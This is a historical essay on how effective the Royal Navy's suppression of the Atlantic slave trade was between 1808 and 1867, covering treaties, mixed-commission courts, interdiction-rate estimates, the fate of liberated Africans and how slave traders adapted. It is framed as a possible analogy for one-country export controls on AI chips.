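# How effective Britain's naval suppression of the Atlantic slave trade was, and what it implies for one-country control of AI chips

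## The British campaign and the trade it tried to stop, 1808–1867

Between 1808 and 1867 Britain used its navy, its diplomats and a good deal of money to try to stop other nations' ships from carrying enslaved Africans across the Atlantic. The visible part was the West Africa Squadron, the Royal Navy force that patrolled the West African coast against slave ships from 1808 to the 1860s. The wider suppression campaign also used treaties, courts, bribes and threats. According to *The Royal Navy and the suppression of the Atlantic slave trade* (Wills, 2012), a court in Freetown, Sierra Leone, judged its last slave ship in 1864, and the last transatlantic slave ship probably landed its captives in Cuba in 1867.

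People now cite the campaign in arguments about artificial intelligence because the United States uses export controls to keep AI chips from China and some other countries. These controls forbid the sale of certain goods to certain foreign buyers or require a licence for it. AI chips are the specialised processors used to train and run large AI models. Proposals for one country to limit compute, the computing power available for AI, depend on whether a powerful state can curb a profitable trade that other governments tolerate, as Britain tried to do for sixty years.

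### The trade after Britain left it

Before Britain began policing the slave trade, it was the leading carrier, with roughly 45 percent of the captives taken to the Americas in the 1780s and 1790s, according to Burroughs (2015) in *Suppression of the Atlantic slave trade*. The Abolition Act of 1807 made the trade illegal for British subjects from the start of 1808, and offenders faced losing the ship and paying £100 for every captive aboard. From 1811 a convicted trader faced fourteen years' transportation to a penal colony, and in 1814 Parliament also banned lending to foreign slavers. Open British slaving soon ended, but merchants under other flags took over the business. By the 1820s, Burroughs reports, the trade was nearly as large as in the 1780s and 1790s, its busiest decades.

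Wills estimates that 3.2 million people were embarked between 1808 and 1863. Slavers took about 12.5 million people aboard over the whole life of the Atlantic trade, so roughly one in four left Africa after Britain had banned its own slave trade. Most were sold in Brazil and Cuba. Brazil, a Portuguese possession until it became independent in the 1820s, used them on sugar and coffee plantations. Cuba, a Spanish colony, used them chiefly to produce sugar. Spanish Puerto Rico was a smaller market. The United States passed its own ban in 1807 and had effectively stopped imports within a decade, according to Martinez (2008), in *Antislavery Courts and the Dawn of International Human Rights Law*, though it put few resources into policing American-flagged ships at sea.

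Winds and currents split the traffic into two systems. In the South Atlantic they turn anticlockwise, which made the passage between Brazil and Angola easy, so merchants in Rio de Janeiro could fit out ships, buy captives and bring them back without stopping at a European port. In the North Atlantic they turn clockwise, and ships from Europe, North America and increasingly Havana sailed to West Africa and then to the Caribbean. The systems overlapped, since traders from Bahia in north-eastern Brazil bought heavily in the Bight of Benin, north of the equator, and Cuban buyers also went south of it. The division still mattered a great deal, because for more than twenty years the main treaty with Portugal applied only north of the equator.

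The British ban created a problem for the navy because, if only British ships stopped, the trade would move to other flags. This is an example of displacement, the movement of a banned trade to other routes, flags, suppliers or methods when one is blocked. Rival colonies would also keep receiving new enslaved workers while British ones did not. Martinez notes that the British West Indian planters, the strongest opponents of the 1807 Act, quickly began to support action against other countries' slavers.

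Britain sent a small force. Sir George Collier, the squadron's first commodore, had six ships in 1818 for some 2,000 miles of coast, from around Cape Verde to Luanda in Angola, and the number stayed below ten throughout the 1820s. The squadron later grew. Wills counts 27 ships in 1848, while Burroughs puts the peak at more than 36 vessels and 4,000 men in the mid- to late 1840s, when the squadron made up about 15 percent of the warships in commission. The navy generally sent its smallest warships, with crews of 60 to 135.

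### How a capture worked

A capture began when a lookout sighted a suspicious sail and the cruiser gave chase. Many slave ships escaped at this stage by outrunning or fooling the cruiser. Some of the squadron's ships were former slave ships, including the *Black Joke*.

If the cruiser caught up, an officer went aboard to search. Under the treaties that Britain signed from 1817 onwards, only warships with special written instructions could search, they needed reasonable grounds for suspicion, and an officer of suitable rank had to do it "in the most mild manner". The hard part was working out which country the ship really belonged to (slavers often carried two flags and two sets of papers), what the treaty with that country allowed, and whether the place of capture fell within it. A captain earned prize money if he judged correctly but, as Burroughs points out, could be personally liable for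 compensation to the slaver's owner if he was wrong.

The captor next put a junior officer and a few sailors, the prize crew, aboard the slaver to sail it to a port with a court. The captives usually stayed aboard for this voyage. Sometimes a surgeon went with them, or the cruiser took the sick on board, and when many were too ill to travel, the navy landed the worst cases at the nearest port. Some almost always died before the court gave judgment. Martinez found deaths on all ten ships that came before the Anglo-Portuguese court at Sierra Leone in the second half of 1838, ranging from two to thirty-one per ship.

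The tribunal was typically a court of mixed commission, in which judges from Britain and a treaty partner decided whether the captured ship was a slaver. Each of the early treaties provided for two such courts, one on British soil and one in the partner's territory, and from 1819 they sat in Freetown, Havana, Rio de Janeiro and Suriname. The captor handed over the ship's papers and a sworn account of the capture. A registrar asked witnesses from both ships a standard list of questions, and proctors, who were not always lawyers, argued for the two sides. The treaties gave the judges twenty days to rule, but they took anywhere from a few days to several months, and their decision could not be appealed. If the two judges disagreed, the court drew lots between two arbitrators, one from each country, to decide which would cast the deciding vote.

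Martinez tallies 109 cases before the Anglo-Brazilian court at Freetown. British judges decided 81 of them alone, because tropical disease killed officials and Brazil was slow to replace its own. In the other 28, the British and Brazilian judges agreed 18 times and split ten times. The arbitrator sided with his own countryman in every split, so drawing lots for the arbitrator decided the case. Outcomes also depended on where a court sat. The Freetown courts condemned 484 ships and released 29, while those at Rio condemned 25 and released 14. The court at Luanda, where the Portuguese judges of 1844–45 were notorious slave traders, condemned five and released six.

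The owner of a condemned ship lost it. Officials auctioned the ship, and the two governments split the proceeds. In later years, officials broke up some ships before selling them so that buyers could not send them straight back to Africa for more captives. The captors' reward came from the prize money and a bounty from the British government. Between 1839 and 1843, one fast and successful naval ship earned its commander £2,628, the flag officer above him £1,359, and the rest of the crew more than £2,000 to share.

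The courts could not punish the crews of slave ships. A few sailors went home for trial, but others fled or walked off in port. In 1841 the British commissioners at Sierra Leone complained that such men were helping to crew other slave ships. The courts later gained the power to hold crews until their own governments could try them.

The captives received certificates of freedom, and a clerk recorded each person's name, age, language and identifying marks. British officials used the term "liberated Africans" for people taken off captured slave ships and placed under British or other official control, often as apprentices. The Freetown courts registered about 65,000 of them between 1819 and 1846, the Havana courts about 10,000 and those at Rio 3,000. How free they were in practice depended on where they landed. In Cuba and Brazil, officials and private masters kept them in one apprenticeship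 after another, and Lord Palmerston, three times Foreign Secretary in these years, described them as "virtually slaves". In one Havana case, a family sent a woman to a sugar plantation even though the court had freed her. When she hid her daughter to prevent a sale, the authorities jailed her. Both finally got their papers after the British consul intervened.

Historians disagree about what freedom meant for people taken off slave ships and brought to Sierra Leone. Martinez holds that those who stayed in British territory there did benefit from their freedom, as ordinary labourers in the colony. Burroughs looks at those whom officials apprenticed or shipped on to the West Indies as "free emigrants", and finds that their position cannot be clearly distinguished from the bonded labour they had escaped. Both can be right, because they describe different people. When the capture statistics list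 someone as "freed", we know that the person left a slave ship, but not much about what happened next.

### The legal powers, and whose consent they had

In the first years Britain asked few governments for permission to search their ships, because it was at war. The law of nations, as lawyers then called international law, allowed a navy in wartime to stop merchant ships and check whether they belonged to the enemy or were helping him. The British navy used this right of search against slavers as well. In 1808 a British warship took the *Amedie*, an American-flagged vessel on its way to Cuba with 105 captives. The appeal judges in London upheld the seizure in 1810. They reasoned that because Parliament had declared the trade contrary to justice, a court could presume it unlawful unless the owner proved that his own country permitted it, which the United States did not.

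Even during the war, British courts did not uphold every seizure. The colonial court at Sierra Leone condemned the *Diana*, a Swedish slaver, on the ground that no civilised country still authorised the trade. Sir William Scott, judge of the High Court of Admiralty, refused to recognise that principle and reversed the sentence, according to the case extract in University of Chicago Press's *Article 1, Section 9, Clause 1*. Burroughs concludes that, in its wartime seizures as a whole, the navy worked "on the fringes of, and sometimes outside, international law".

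Peace removed the legal basis for searching foreign ships. The government conceded in July 1816 that peacetime searches were illegal, and the decisive judgment came on 15 December 1817, in the High Court of Admiralty's *Le Louis*. According to the case report, a French ship left Martinique in January 1816 for the African coast, and in March the British cutter *Queen Charlotte* caught it off Cape Mesurada, near present-day Monrovia. The French crew resisted and killed eight of the British. The captors argued that France had by then abolished the trade, that the ship was about to take on twelve captives, and that people who came to court with "hands stained with blood" could not ask for their property back.

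Scott opposed the slave trade and said so from the bench, but he ruled for the French owners. He held that in peacetime a navy could stop a foreign ship only for piracy or under a treaty with the ship's own country. As Securing Europe's *The ‘melancholy transaction’. Judging slavery and piracy in 1817* explains, he would not extend piracy to cover slaving, because pirates attacked anyone and alarmed everyone, while slave traders confined their business to particular countries. He also held that France's treaty promise to end the trade did not authorise foreigners to enforce a ban. Britain, he said, could not free Africa by "trampling on the independence of other states in Europe".

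*Securing Europe* credits the ruling in *Le Louis* with turning British diplomacy towards treaties. But Britain had signed treaties with Portugal in July 1817 and with Spain in September, before Scott gave judgment, which suggests that the ruling played a slightly different role. The Foreign Office had seen the problem coming, and the ruling closed off the alternative to treaties.

The treaties required other countries' consent, and Britain paid for much of it. Portugal agreed in 1815 to ban the trade north of the equator in return for £300,000 and cancellation of the balance of a £600,000 loan. Britain apparently didn't pay the £300,000 and had to promise it again, with interest, in the 1817 treaty, which added the right of search and the mixed courts. Spain accepted £400,000 and banned the trade north of the equator at once and everywhere from 30 May 1820. The Netherlands signed in 1818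 with little persuasion. Brazil joined in 1826 in return for British recognition of its independence. France turned down an offer of cash or a West Indian island in 1814, banned the trade the following year under its own law, and never joined the courts. The United States refused a mutual right of search until 1862.

Portugal's limit at the equator left most of its trade untouched, because most of it went to Brazil. For example, a British cruiser seized the *Maria da Gloria* with more than 400 captives aboard and took it to Rio, where the mixed court declined the case because the ship was Portuguese, not Brazilian. A prize crew then sailed it back across the Atlantic to Freetown. In 1834 the British commissioners there, sitting alone, found that the capture had taken place south of the equator. They reluctantly returned the ship to its owner with the captives still aboard, and it set off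 for the Americas again. Joseph Denman, the young lieutenant in charge of the prize, had spent four months aboard and became one of the navy's most persistent campaigners for tougher methods.

The other large gap was that a court could at first condemn a ship only if it had captives on board when the navy stopped it. A slaver could wait off the coast in full view with shackles in the hold, as long as it had no captives aboard. Amendments with Spain in 1822 and Portugal in 1823 extended the rule to ships that had carried captives earlier in the same voyage. The real remedy was the equipment clause, a treaty term that let the navy seize a ship fitted out for slaving even if it carried no captives. Judges looked for manacles, planks for an extra deck, and far more food and water than the crew needed. Spain accepted the clause in June 1835 and Portugal in 1842. (Wills dates such seizures from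 1839, which overlooks the Spanish treaty.) Brazil's legislature never ratified such a clause. From 1839 the British judges in the Anglo-Brazilian courts condemned equipped ships anyway by reinterpreting the old treaty. Martinez thinks the Brazilian judges who objected probably had the better legal argument.

Once Spain had given way, slavers took to the Portuguese flag. Portugal would not sign a new treaty, so Palmerston decided to act without one. His lawyers argued that the 1817 treaty allowed slaving only between Portuguese possessions south of the equator. They reasoned that because Portugal had had no possessions in the Americas since Brazil's independence, every transatlantic slave voyage under its flag broke the treaty, and Britain could enforce the treaty by its own means. Palmerston knew Portugal might see this as hostile, and wrote privately that if it declared war, "so much the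 better".

The House of Lords rejected the first version of the bill, partly because the Duke of Wellington and others feared it would bring the country to the brink of war. The government got round the objection by having the Crown order the seizures and then asking Parliament only to protect the officers who carried them out. According to *Myths and lessons of liberal intervention* (2012), the Act of 1839 let British vice-admiralty courts (colonial courts for maritime cases, with no foreign judges) condemn Portuguese slave ships, extended seizure to ships that were merely equipped for the trade, and paid bounties for captures south of the equator. Portugal called it "a gross usurpation of power" but did not fight. Three years later it signed a comprehensive treaty, so the unilateral measure ended in grudging consent.

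Britain's right of search under its treaty with Brazil expired in March 1845, and Brazil declined to renew it. Under the 1826 treaty, however, slaving by Brazilians was also to be "deemed and treated as piracy", and any navy may seize pirates. Scott had ruled in 1817 that slaving was not piracy under general law, but the government of 1845, with Lord Aberdeen as Foreign Secretary, argued in effect that Brazil had agreed to treat it as such. The Aberdeen Act of August 1845 therefore sent Brazilian slavers, and ships without a flag, to British courts. In the first half of 1848, the court at St Helena heard 33 cases, of which 19 involved Brazilian ships and the rest ships without papers. Britain went further in 1850, when its warships attacked slavers inside Brazilian harbours. The Act was not repealed until 1869.

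The legality of raids on African soil was also uncertain. In 1840 Denman, by then a captain, landed at Gallinas, near Sierra Leone, to rescue a kidnapped British subject and her infant. He induced the local chief to sign a treaty against the trade and, with the chief's men, burned the Spanish traders' storehouses. The British government promoted him. Then Aberdeen replaced Palmerston and circulated legal advice that such raids were unlawful, and the trade there resumed. One trader sued Denman for £180,000. The court did not find for Denman until 1848. The Queen's advocate then advised that raids were lawful where a treaty with the local ruler authorised them.

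The table shows which of these powers amounted to unilateral enforcement, in which one state acts against other states' ships or firms without their governments' consent.

| Years | Power | Consent of the other government |
|---|---|---|
| 1808–1815 | Wartime search and seizure | None, except a partial Portuguese ban by treaty in 1810 |
| 1816–1817 | Peacetime seizure, until *Le Louis* | None, and unlawful |
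| From 1817 | Right of search and mixed courts: Portugal, Spain, the Netherlands, later Brazil and others | Yes, often in return for money or recognition |
| From 1835 | Equipment clause: Spain 1835, Portugal 1842 | Yes |
| 1839–1845 | Mixed courts condemn equipped Brazilian ships | Disputed reading of an existing treaty |
| 1839–1842 | Act against Portuguese ships | None |
| 1845–1869 | Aberdeen Act against Brazilian ships | None, beyond the disputed piracy article |
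| From 1862 | Mutual right of search with the United States | Yes |

A good part of the campaign relied on cooperation with other countries. Martinez counts more than 600 cases and almost 80,000 people freed in the mixed courts, which is between two fifths and half of everyone the navy took off slave ships, depending on the estimate of the total. She concludes that the treaties would have achieved little without British power behind them, and that British power also depended on the treaties.

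### Four meanings of "effective"

Writers who call the campaign a success or a failure are often answering different questions.

One measure of the campaign's effectiveness is the interdiction rate, the share of the trade that the navy intercepted. It can be calculated for voyages or for captives, and the two rates can differ widely. Wills puts the share of captives freed at 6.2 percent for the whole period, while Martinez finds that in the late 1830s and early 1840s about one in every five or six known slave ships came before a mixed court. Part of the gap arises because the figures cover different dates. Part comes from the equipment clause, under which the navy could seize empty slave ships, since each counted as a captured voyage but added nobody to the number freed. A rising number of captures also does not show that the patrols were succeeding, because, as Burroughs observes, the navy's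 best periods often coincided with growth in the trade.

Even with a low interdiction rate, the campaign could have had a large effect if the risk of capture kept other voyages from sailing. Measuring that effect requires an estimate of how much trade there would have been without the campaign. Burroughs believes the patrols probably spared hundreds of thousands of Africans the crossing by raising costs and risks. Martinez calculates a smaller figure from the ships that the mixed courts condemned with no captives aboard. There were at least 225 of them, and at about 400 people per ship they would have carried 90,000 people. But nobody knows how many of those people left Africa on other vessels instead, so 90,000 is closer to a ceiling on the number spared by those seizures than to an estimate.

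Ending the trade is a stricter test still, because a patrol can raise a trade's costs for decades without ending it. Martinez and *Myths and lessons of liberal intervention* agree that the traffic to Brazil stopped when the Brazilian government began to enforce its own law, and that British pressure contributed to that decision. *Myths and lessons of liberal intervention* objects strongly to accounts that give the navy all the credit and leave out the Brazilian state. The dispute is over how much of the change in the buying countries Britain caused, and figures for captures at sea cannot resolve it.

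A final question is whether the results justified the money spent, the sailors' deaths and the harm to captives. Some contemporaries thought the patrols made the crossing worse for captives still being shipped, because the trade passed to men who took greater risks and packed more people into each ship. For this reason, someone could accept that the navy prevented a good deal of trade and still conclude that Britain should have directed its effort elsewhere.

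## What the capture records show

The interdiction rate, meaning the share of slave ships caught, is hard to calculate for a smuggling trade. Naval and court papers give a good count of the ships that cruisers caught, but nobody kept a list of the ones that got through. Most modern estimates of the whole trade come from SlaveVoyages, a public database of transatlantic slave voyages, so the rates depend on how well its compilers have filled the gaps in the records.

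### Counting an illegal trade

From the late 1960s historians copied voyage records from the archives into machine-readable files. By the late 1980s they had about 11,000 voyages in sixteen sets, some of which overlapped. Eltis recounts in *The Trans-Atlantic Slave Trade Database* (2021) that he and Stephen Behrendt got the idea for a single database when they met by chance in the British Public Record Office in 1990. The team published 27,233 voyages on CD-ROM in 1999, but included too few Latin American voyages. This was a serious fault for the years after 1807, when most captives went to Brazil and Cuba, so researchers spent 2001 to 2005 in Portuguese- and Spanish-language archives around the Atlantic. The database now holds about 36,000 voyages, and Eltis thinks it has some information on more than 80 percent of all transatlantic slave voyages.

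Each entry is a voyage, included only if it has a year, a location, a reliable source and a finding that it was a slaving venture. The evidence is best for 1700 to 1820 and less certain after the trade became illegal. Owners and captains hid their involvement, flew flags of convenience and sometimes changed a ship's identity more than once on a single voyage. Naval reports, court records, newspapers and plentiful papers in Brazil and Cuba partly make up for this, but Eltis notes that a disproportionate share of users' corrections concern the sixty years after 1807.

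Disguise can also make one voyage look like two. Iberian ships often had long names that combined those of several saints, and clerks recorded different parts. SlaveVoyages (2008) warns in its methods guide that double-counting is more likely for Spanish, Portuguese and Brazilian ships than for others. After the British Acts of 1839 and 1845 against Portuguese and Brazilian slavers, many ships stopped carrying registration papers, so nobody can now assign them to a country.

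The compilers also have to estimate how many people were aboard on many voyages. Only about 8,300 of the 36,000 voyages have a reported figure for captives embarked, and about 18,300 have one for captives landed. Where one of the two figures survives, the compilers work out the other from the average death rate for the part of Africa where the captives embarked. For example, a ship that landed 300 people from the Bight of Biafra, where losses averaged 18.8 percent, enters the database with about 370 embarked. The same ship from West-Central Africa, where losses averaged 9.2 percent, enters with about 330. For the roughly 12,800 voyages with neither figure, the compilers use the average for ships of the same rig and period, or for the same place of trade.

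The last step is to allow for voyages that left no trace. SlaveVoyages' *The Trans-Atlantic Slave Trade Database* estimates how many people were taken from Africa, using the voyage records and, for some regions, more accurate published series. It then divides that estimate by the average number of people per ship. For the whole trade, 12.52 million people at 304 per voyage gives about 41,200 voyages. The figure of about 9,000 voyages after 1807 is inferred from an estimate in the same way. If the unrecorded ships were smaller than the recorded ones, there were more than 9,000 voyages and the navy caught a smaller share of them. *Research Note on Captive Atlantic Flows* (2020) instead uses Bayesian statistics on 40 distinct routes to estimate the missing voyages and captives decade by decade.

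### Four totals for the people freed

The most familiar figures for the West Africa Squadron are about 1,600 ships captured and 150,000 people freed, usually between 1808 and 1860, and they tend to appear without a source. A second total, 1,985 ships and 177,000 people, comes from an essay by Grandio Moraguez, first published by Emory University. It uses the Voyages Database and covers the sixty years after 1807. The essay refers to the cruisers of several former slave-trading nations, of which Britain was the most active, though people often quote the total as a British achievement.

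*The Diaspora of Africans Liberated from Slave Ships in the Nineteenth Century* (Domingues da Silva, Eltis and colleagues, 2014) gives the fullest count, with 180,969 people landed between 1800 and 1867 after captures by Britain, the United States, Brazil, Portugal, France, Argentina, Haiti and others. This figure includes survivors of shipwrecks and 3,550 people whom the voyage database leaves out because the navy found them on the African shore, in canoes or on ships bound for African islands. Without those 3,550, the total is 177,419, almost exactly the essay's number, though the two figures may come from different editions of the data.

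Domingues da Silva and colleagues also break down the number of people freed by who freed them. The courts of mixed commission declared 84,700 people free, 66,600 of them at Sierra Leone, and British admiralty courts freed another 75,600. American courts freed 6,346, Brazilian, Portuguese and French tribunals together freed about 8,000, and Haiti's navy took 808 people off three ships between 1811 and 1819. The mixed-court totals are higher than the court registers because some people died before a clerk could enter them, and several thousand had left the ship before it reached court. Domingues da Silva and colleagues estimate that Britain had some control over what happened to 156,000 of those landed. So 150,000 is a reasonable round figure for Britain, but it is too high for the West Africa Squadron alone, since British ships also made captures off Cuba and Brazil.

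A historian of the squadron's officers, writing in The Conversation, gives the highest total, "nearly 200,000" people released by the Royal Navy. That is more than the 2014 study finds for all navies together. It may count everyone aboard at capture, including the many who died before landing. It may also include groups that the study excludes, chiefly some 15,000 people whom the Cuban government seized after 1835 and whose lives, in the authors' view, barely differed from slavery. Adding those groups would bring the study's total to about 197,000. The term "liberated Africans" can also cause confusion, because historians use it for people freed in the Indian Ocean too, as *Liberated Africans* (2021) does, and the Atlantic totals leave most of them out.

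| Total | Whose captures | Waters and years | Share of 3.2 million embarked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150,000 people, 1,600 ships | Credited to the West Africa Squadron; closer to all British captures | West Africa, usually 1808–1860 | 4.7% |
| 177,000 people, 1,985 ships | Several navies | Atlantic, sixty years after 1807 | 5.5% |
| 180,969 people | All navies, plus wrecks and seizures ashore | Atlantic, 1800–1867 | 5.7% |
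| Nearly 200,000 people | Credited to the Royal Navy | Atlantic, about 1807–1867 | 6.3% |

Whichever total is used, the interdiction rate for captives is between about one in 21 and one in 16. These rates are slightly too low because they compare people who survived to land after a capture with everyone who left Africa. Comparing the 181,000 survivors with the 2.8 million people who landed anywhere gives 6.5 percent.

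A larger correction is to leave out the legal trade. Much of the trade after 1807 was legal for the people conducting it, to Cuba until 1820 and to Brazil until 1830, and the navy had no right to stop it. Domingues da Silva and colleagues estimate that excluding this trade would double the share of captives intercepted, which makes it roughly one in eight. The corrected rate is a better measure of how well the patrols enforced the bans that existed, though the lower rate better shows how much of the whole trade they intercepted. Domingues da Silva and colleagues conclude that even with the correction, the squadrons "never came close to achieving their objective".

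### Why the share of ships is so much higher

According to the same study, cruisers stopped nearly a quarter of the 9,000 slaving ventures after 1807. The essay's 1,985 ships would be 22 percent. The rate for ships is three or four times the rate for captives, mostly because only one in three of the ships the navies seized had captives aboard. A third of 1,985 is about 660 ships, or 7 percent of all ventures, which is close to the rate for captives.

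The share of captured ships that had no captives aboard depends on which captures are counted. According to SlaveVoyages, the British took more than 1,200 vessels to Sierra Leone, St Helena and other ports on the African side of the Atlantic, and nearly half of them carried captives.

Other published capture rates for ships use different definitions. Martinez's figure of one in five or six for the mixed courts is an average of 18.8 percent of known voyages between 1830 and 1845. It is too low as a measure of all captures because it leaves out ships that went to British vice-admiralty courts. Martinez notes that it is also biased upward, because the database was compiled partly from court records and so is more likely to include captured ships. Dividing by the estimated 9,000 ventures, as the 2014 study does, reduces this second problem.

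Martinez cites Christopher Lloyd, whose *The Navy and the Slave Trade* (1949) was for decades the standard naval history, for the estimate that the navy captured one slaving vessel in four. A rate of 10 percent is also attributed to Lloyd. For the estimate that mixed or national courts condemned one vessel in five, Martinez cites an earlier book by Eltis. These rates are all for ships, and multiplying them by the number of captives in the trade would greatly overstate how many people the navy freed.

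### Differences by period, law and region

Captures began slowly. Freetown received 7,833 people before 1816, about a thousand a year, and roughly twice as many a year in the 1830s and 1840s. Of all the people freed, 62 percent came off ships captured before 1840, but slave ships also carried more people in those years. According to figures from Domingues da Silva and colleagues, slave ships landed more than 1.8 million people between 1808 and 1839 and fewer than a million between 1840 and 1867. The share of captives intercepted was therefore at most about 6 percent in the earlier period and at least 7 percent in the later one.

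The navy may have become better at catching slave ships after 1840, but the comparison includes the legal trade, all of which took place before then. If we count only voyages the navy was allowed to stop, the capture rate before 1840 rises a good deal and the improvement may disappear.

The figures for ships show the effect of changes in the law more clearly. Of the known voyages that set out in 1835, the year Spain accepted the equipment clause, 39 percent ended in the mixed courts, the highest share Martinez finds for any year. This is probably the best single piece of evidence of the clause's effect, though captured ships are overrepresented among known voyages, which inflates the figure.

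The Acts of 1839 and 1845 sent cases to British vice-admiralty courts instead of the mixed courts, so a graph of mixed-court cases alone falls steeply in the 1840s. The fall reflects where captains took their prizes more than how many they caught. About 80 percent of the slave ships that landed people at Sierra Leone had arrived by 1845. After that, St Helena, which was much nearer the southern routes, took a larger share.

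Before 1840 the great majority of those freed came from West Africa. More than half had left from four ports, Ouidah, Lagos, Bonny and Calabar, along about 300 miles of what is now Benin and Nigeria. South of the equator most of the trade stayed legal until 1830, and the squadron there did not match its northern counterpart until the very end of the 1830s. After that, most of those freed came from the south. Of the people whose origins Domingues da Silva and colleagues can trace, 45,000 were bound for Cuba, 17,000 for Bahia and only 10,000 for Rio de Janeiro.

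Regional capture rates are less certain because traders may have lied about where they bought captives. From 1815, ships arriving in Bahia usually reported that they had loaded at Cabinda or Malembo, south of the equator, where slaving was still legal for them. According to SlaveVoyages, British officials in Bahia were convinced that these ships were still buying captives in the Bight of Benin, north of it. If the officials were right, the database assigns too many voyages to the south and too few to the north, which makes the northern capture rate look higher than it was.

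The place of trial is also a poor guide to the place of capture. Lloyd counted 403 ships condemned at Sierra Leone by 1840 and only 60 at Havana, Rio and Suriname, and concluded that the Caribbean patrols hardly mattered. Beeler's *Maritime Policing and the Pax Britannica* (2006) shows that some of the ships tried at Sierra Leone had been caught on the American side of the Atlantic. By the 1830s no Anglo-Portuguese court sat in the Americas, so a captain who seized a Portuguese slaver off Cuba and wanted a mixed-court judgment had to send it back across the ocean. Beeler puts the Caribbean share of captures between 1828 and 1839 at more than 25 percent, while Lloyd's method gives less than 13 percent for 1819 to 1840.

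### What happened to the people in the totals

One of Beeler's cases shows how much a total can depend on when captives were counted. On 23 November 1837 HMS *Snake*, under Commander Alexander Milne, caught the *Arrogante* off western Cuba. The ship had left the Gallinas coast with 437 captives, and 406 were alive when it was caught. Milne sent an assistant surgeon aboard, but 74 people died in the next nine days, mostly of dysentery, and 330 reached Port Royal in Jamaica alive. Milne wrote to his brother that the captives were "all actual skeletons".

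Domingues da Silva and colleagues conclude that for most people on captured ships, sickness and death were little different from those on ships that got through. A ship captured off Africa might take almost as long to sail from Bonny to Sierra Leone as a slaver took to reach the eastern Caribbean. In 1863 a naval officer, James Bowly, described a captured ship on which only about 200 of 540 captives survived the passage to Sierra Leone, according to The Conversation. People also died after landing. Domingues da Silva and colleagues report that a third of the Africans put ashore at St Helena during one period had died by the end of it.

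The Abolition Act of 1807 allowed officials to enlist the survivors in the armed forces or bind them as apprentices for up to fourteen years, at any age. In Sierra Leone, the first 167 arrivals were sold as apprentices in 1808. A new governor, Thomas Perronet Thompson, called this slavery and cancelled the contracts, but later issued several hundred apprenticeships himself. In the years that followed, adults served about three years on average, and five-year-olds served thirteen. The army took many of the young men. Of the 7,833 people who reached Freetown before 1816, 2,211 went into the forces, including more than 100 women and girls.

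Sierra Leone then became the best place a captured ship could take the Africans aboard, mainly because it had spare land and no plantations. By 1818 only 9 percent of its liberated Africans were apprentices, nearly all of them children, and most of the others lived in their own villages. Domingues da Silva and colleagues think that well over half of the nearly 100,000 people brought there settled or went home.

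From the early 1840s British officials also recruited liberated Africans for the Caribbean sugar colonies. When volunteers ran out, officials sent people straight from the slave ships and cut off food to those who refused. More than 30,000 people went between 1842 and 1863, and the study describes all of this migration as involuntary. Officials sent perhaps 95 percent of the survivors at St Helena across the Atlantic, the crossing that the navy's captures were meant to prevent, although in the Caribbean they could change employers and their terms were limited.

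People freed in Brazil and Cuba fared worse. Brazilian law required anyone freed after 1831 to go back to Africa, but the government kept them as indentured workers with no fixed term, and the last did not get their freedom until 1864. The mixed court's cases brought 10,799 people to Havana. The British moved about 4,000 of them away, mainly to Trinidad, and Spanish governors eventually freed just over 2,000. None of the rest were free before 1870.

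Grandio Moraguez follows one captive, a boy of ten named Dobo, whom HMS *Speedwell* took off the schooner *Fingal* in March 1826. Officials in Havana renamed him Gabino and assigned him for five years to a rich widow, who paid 612 pesos in bribes to get him and more to extend his term twice. He carried water for her for a small wage. When she died in 1840, her heir stopped paying him, and he appealed to David Turnbull, the British consul. He was freed in June 1841, fifteen years after the navy had nominally freed him. A few months later, a Cuban court sentenced him to eight years in a North African prison for plotting a revolt, and he died in Spain on the way there.

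The essay's estimate that "a few thousand" freed people lived as slaves in all but name looks too low. About 11,000 people freed in Brazil stayed there and worked without wages, and nearly 5,000 remained in Cuba after the removals and releases, not counting the 15,000 whom the Cuban government itself seized.

Some people who had gained real freedom lost it again. Two of the captives on the *Arrogante* spoke English and told Milne's men that they belonged to Sierra Leone. In December 1844 three men swore before a Freetown magistrate that they had been sold to slave traders for the second time. Years before, they had been freed from slave ships, served apprenticeships in the colony and left it to find work along the coast. A Spanish dealer ignored their protest that they were British subjects and put them on the *Engañador*, which a British cruiser then captured. The court freed them again.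 The totals add up the people on each captured ship, so they include these three men twice.

### What a capture rate leaves out

An interdiction rate covers only the voyages that sailed, so it cannot measure deterrence. If patrols caught 6 percent of those voyages, the rate would be 6 percent whether they had deterred half the trade or none of it.

Comparisons between places are just as unreliable, because the navy sent its ships where the trade was heaviest and the treaties let them act. Captures were high in the Bights of Benin and Biafra partly because so many slavers went there, so comparing captures with departures along the coast could wrongly suggest that patrols attracted slave ships. Changes over time are hard to interpret for the same reason. A drop in captures at Lagos could mean that traders had abandoned the port, that they had learned to evade the cruisers, or that the commodore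 had moved his ships to Angola.

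## How slave traders adapted

Slave traders moved to other ports and learned to evade the cruisers. They also put ships legally beyond the navy's reach by loading captives south of the equator or sailing under another country's flag. A larger squadron could catch more ships that ran or hid, but it still had no right to stop ships protected in these ways. Traders also used faster ships, held captives ready on shore, shipped equipment separately and shared ownership, but these measures gave weaker protection because they only reduced the chance of capture or the resulting loss.

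### Loading south of the equator

Britain's treaties with Portugal left the trade south of the equator open, so the simplest response for slave traders was to load captives there. After Britain's 1807 ban, the number of captives shipped from West Africa fell, while the numbers from West-Central Africa (mainly Angola and the Congo) and South-East Africa (mainly Mozambique) dipped briefly and then grew (Fenske and Kala, *1807*, 2017).

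Fenske and Kala use the 1999 edition of the voyage database, which had too few Latin American voyages and so probably understates the growth in the south. But if captains arriving in Bahia falsely reported southern ports, the records would exaggerate that growth. Prices suggest that the shift was real, since captives became cheaper in West Africa and more expensive elsewhere.

The patrols caused only part of this shift. British merchants had been the largest carriers, and when they stopped buying in 1807, West African sellers lost many of their customers before the navy had more than a handful of ships on the coast. Fenske and Kala, drawing on earlier work by Eltis, add that Brazilians with few connections to Europe ran much of the southern trade, and that Britain was reluctant to interfere with its Portuguese ally.

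While the law still let Brazilians buy captives south of the equator, traders who loaded captives north of it could claim to have loaded them further south. *Africa and the American Flag* (1854), by Foote, an American naval officer who had commanded the brig *Perry* on the African coast, reprinted a passenger's account of one such case from the late 1820s. HMS *North Star* chased a large slaver for thirty hours and 300 miles before it stopped. The slaver had taken 562 captives aboard, and in seventeen days the crew had thrown 55 of them into the sea. The captives said they came from north of the equator, which the ship's course made likely, but its papers appeared to comply with the law. After nine hours of investigation, the British captain let the ship go with the captives still aboard.

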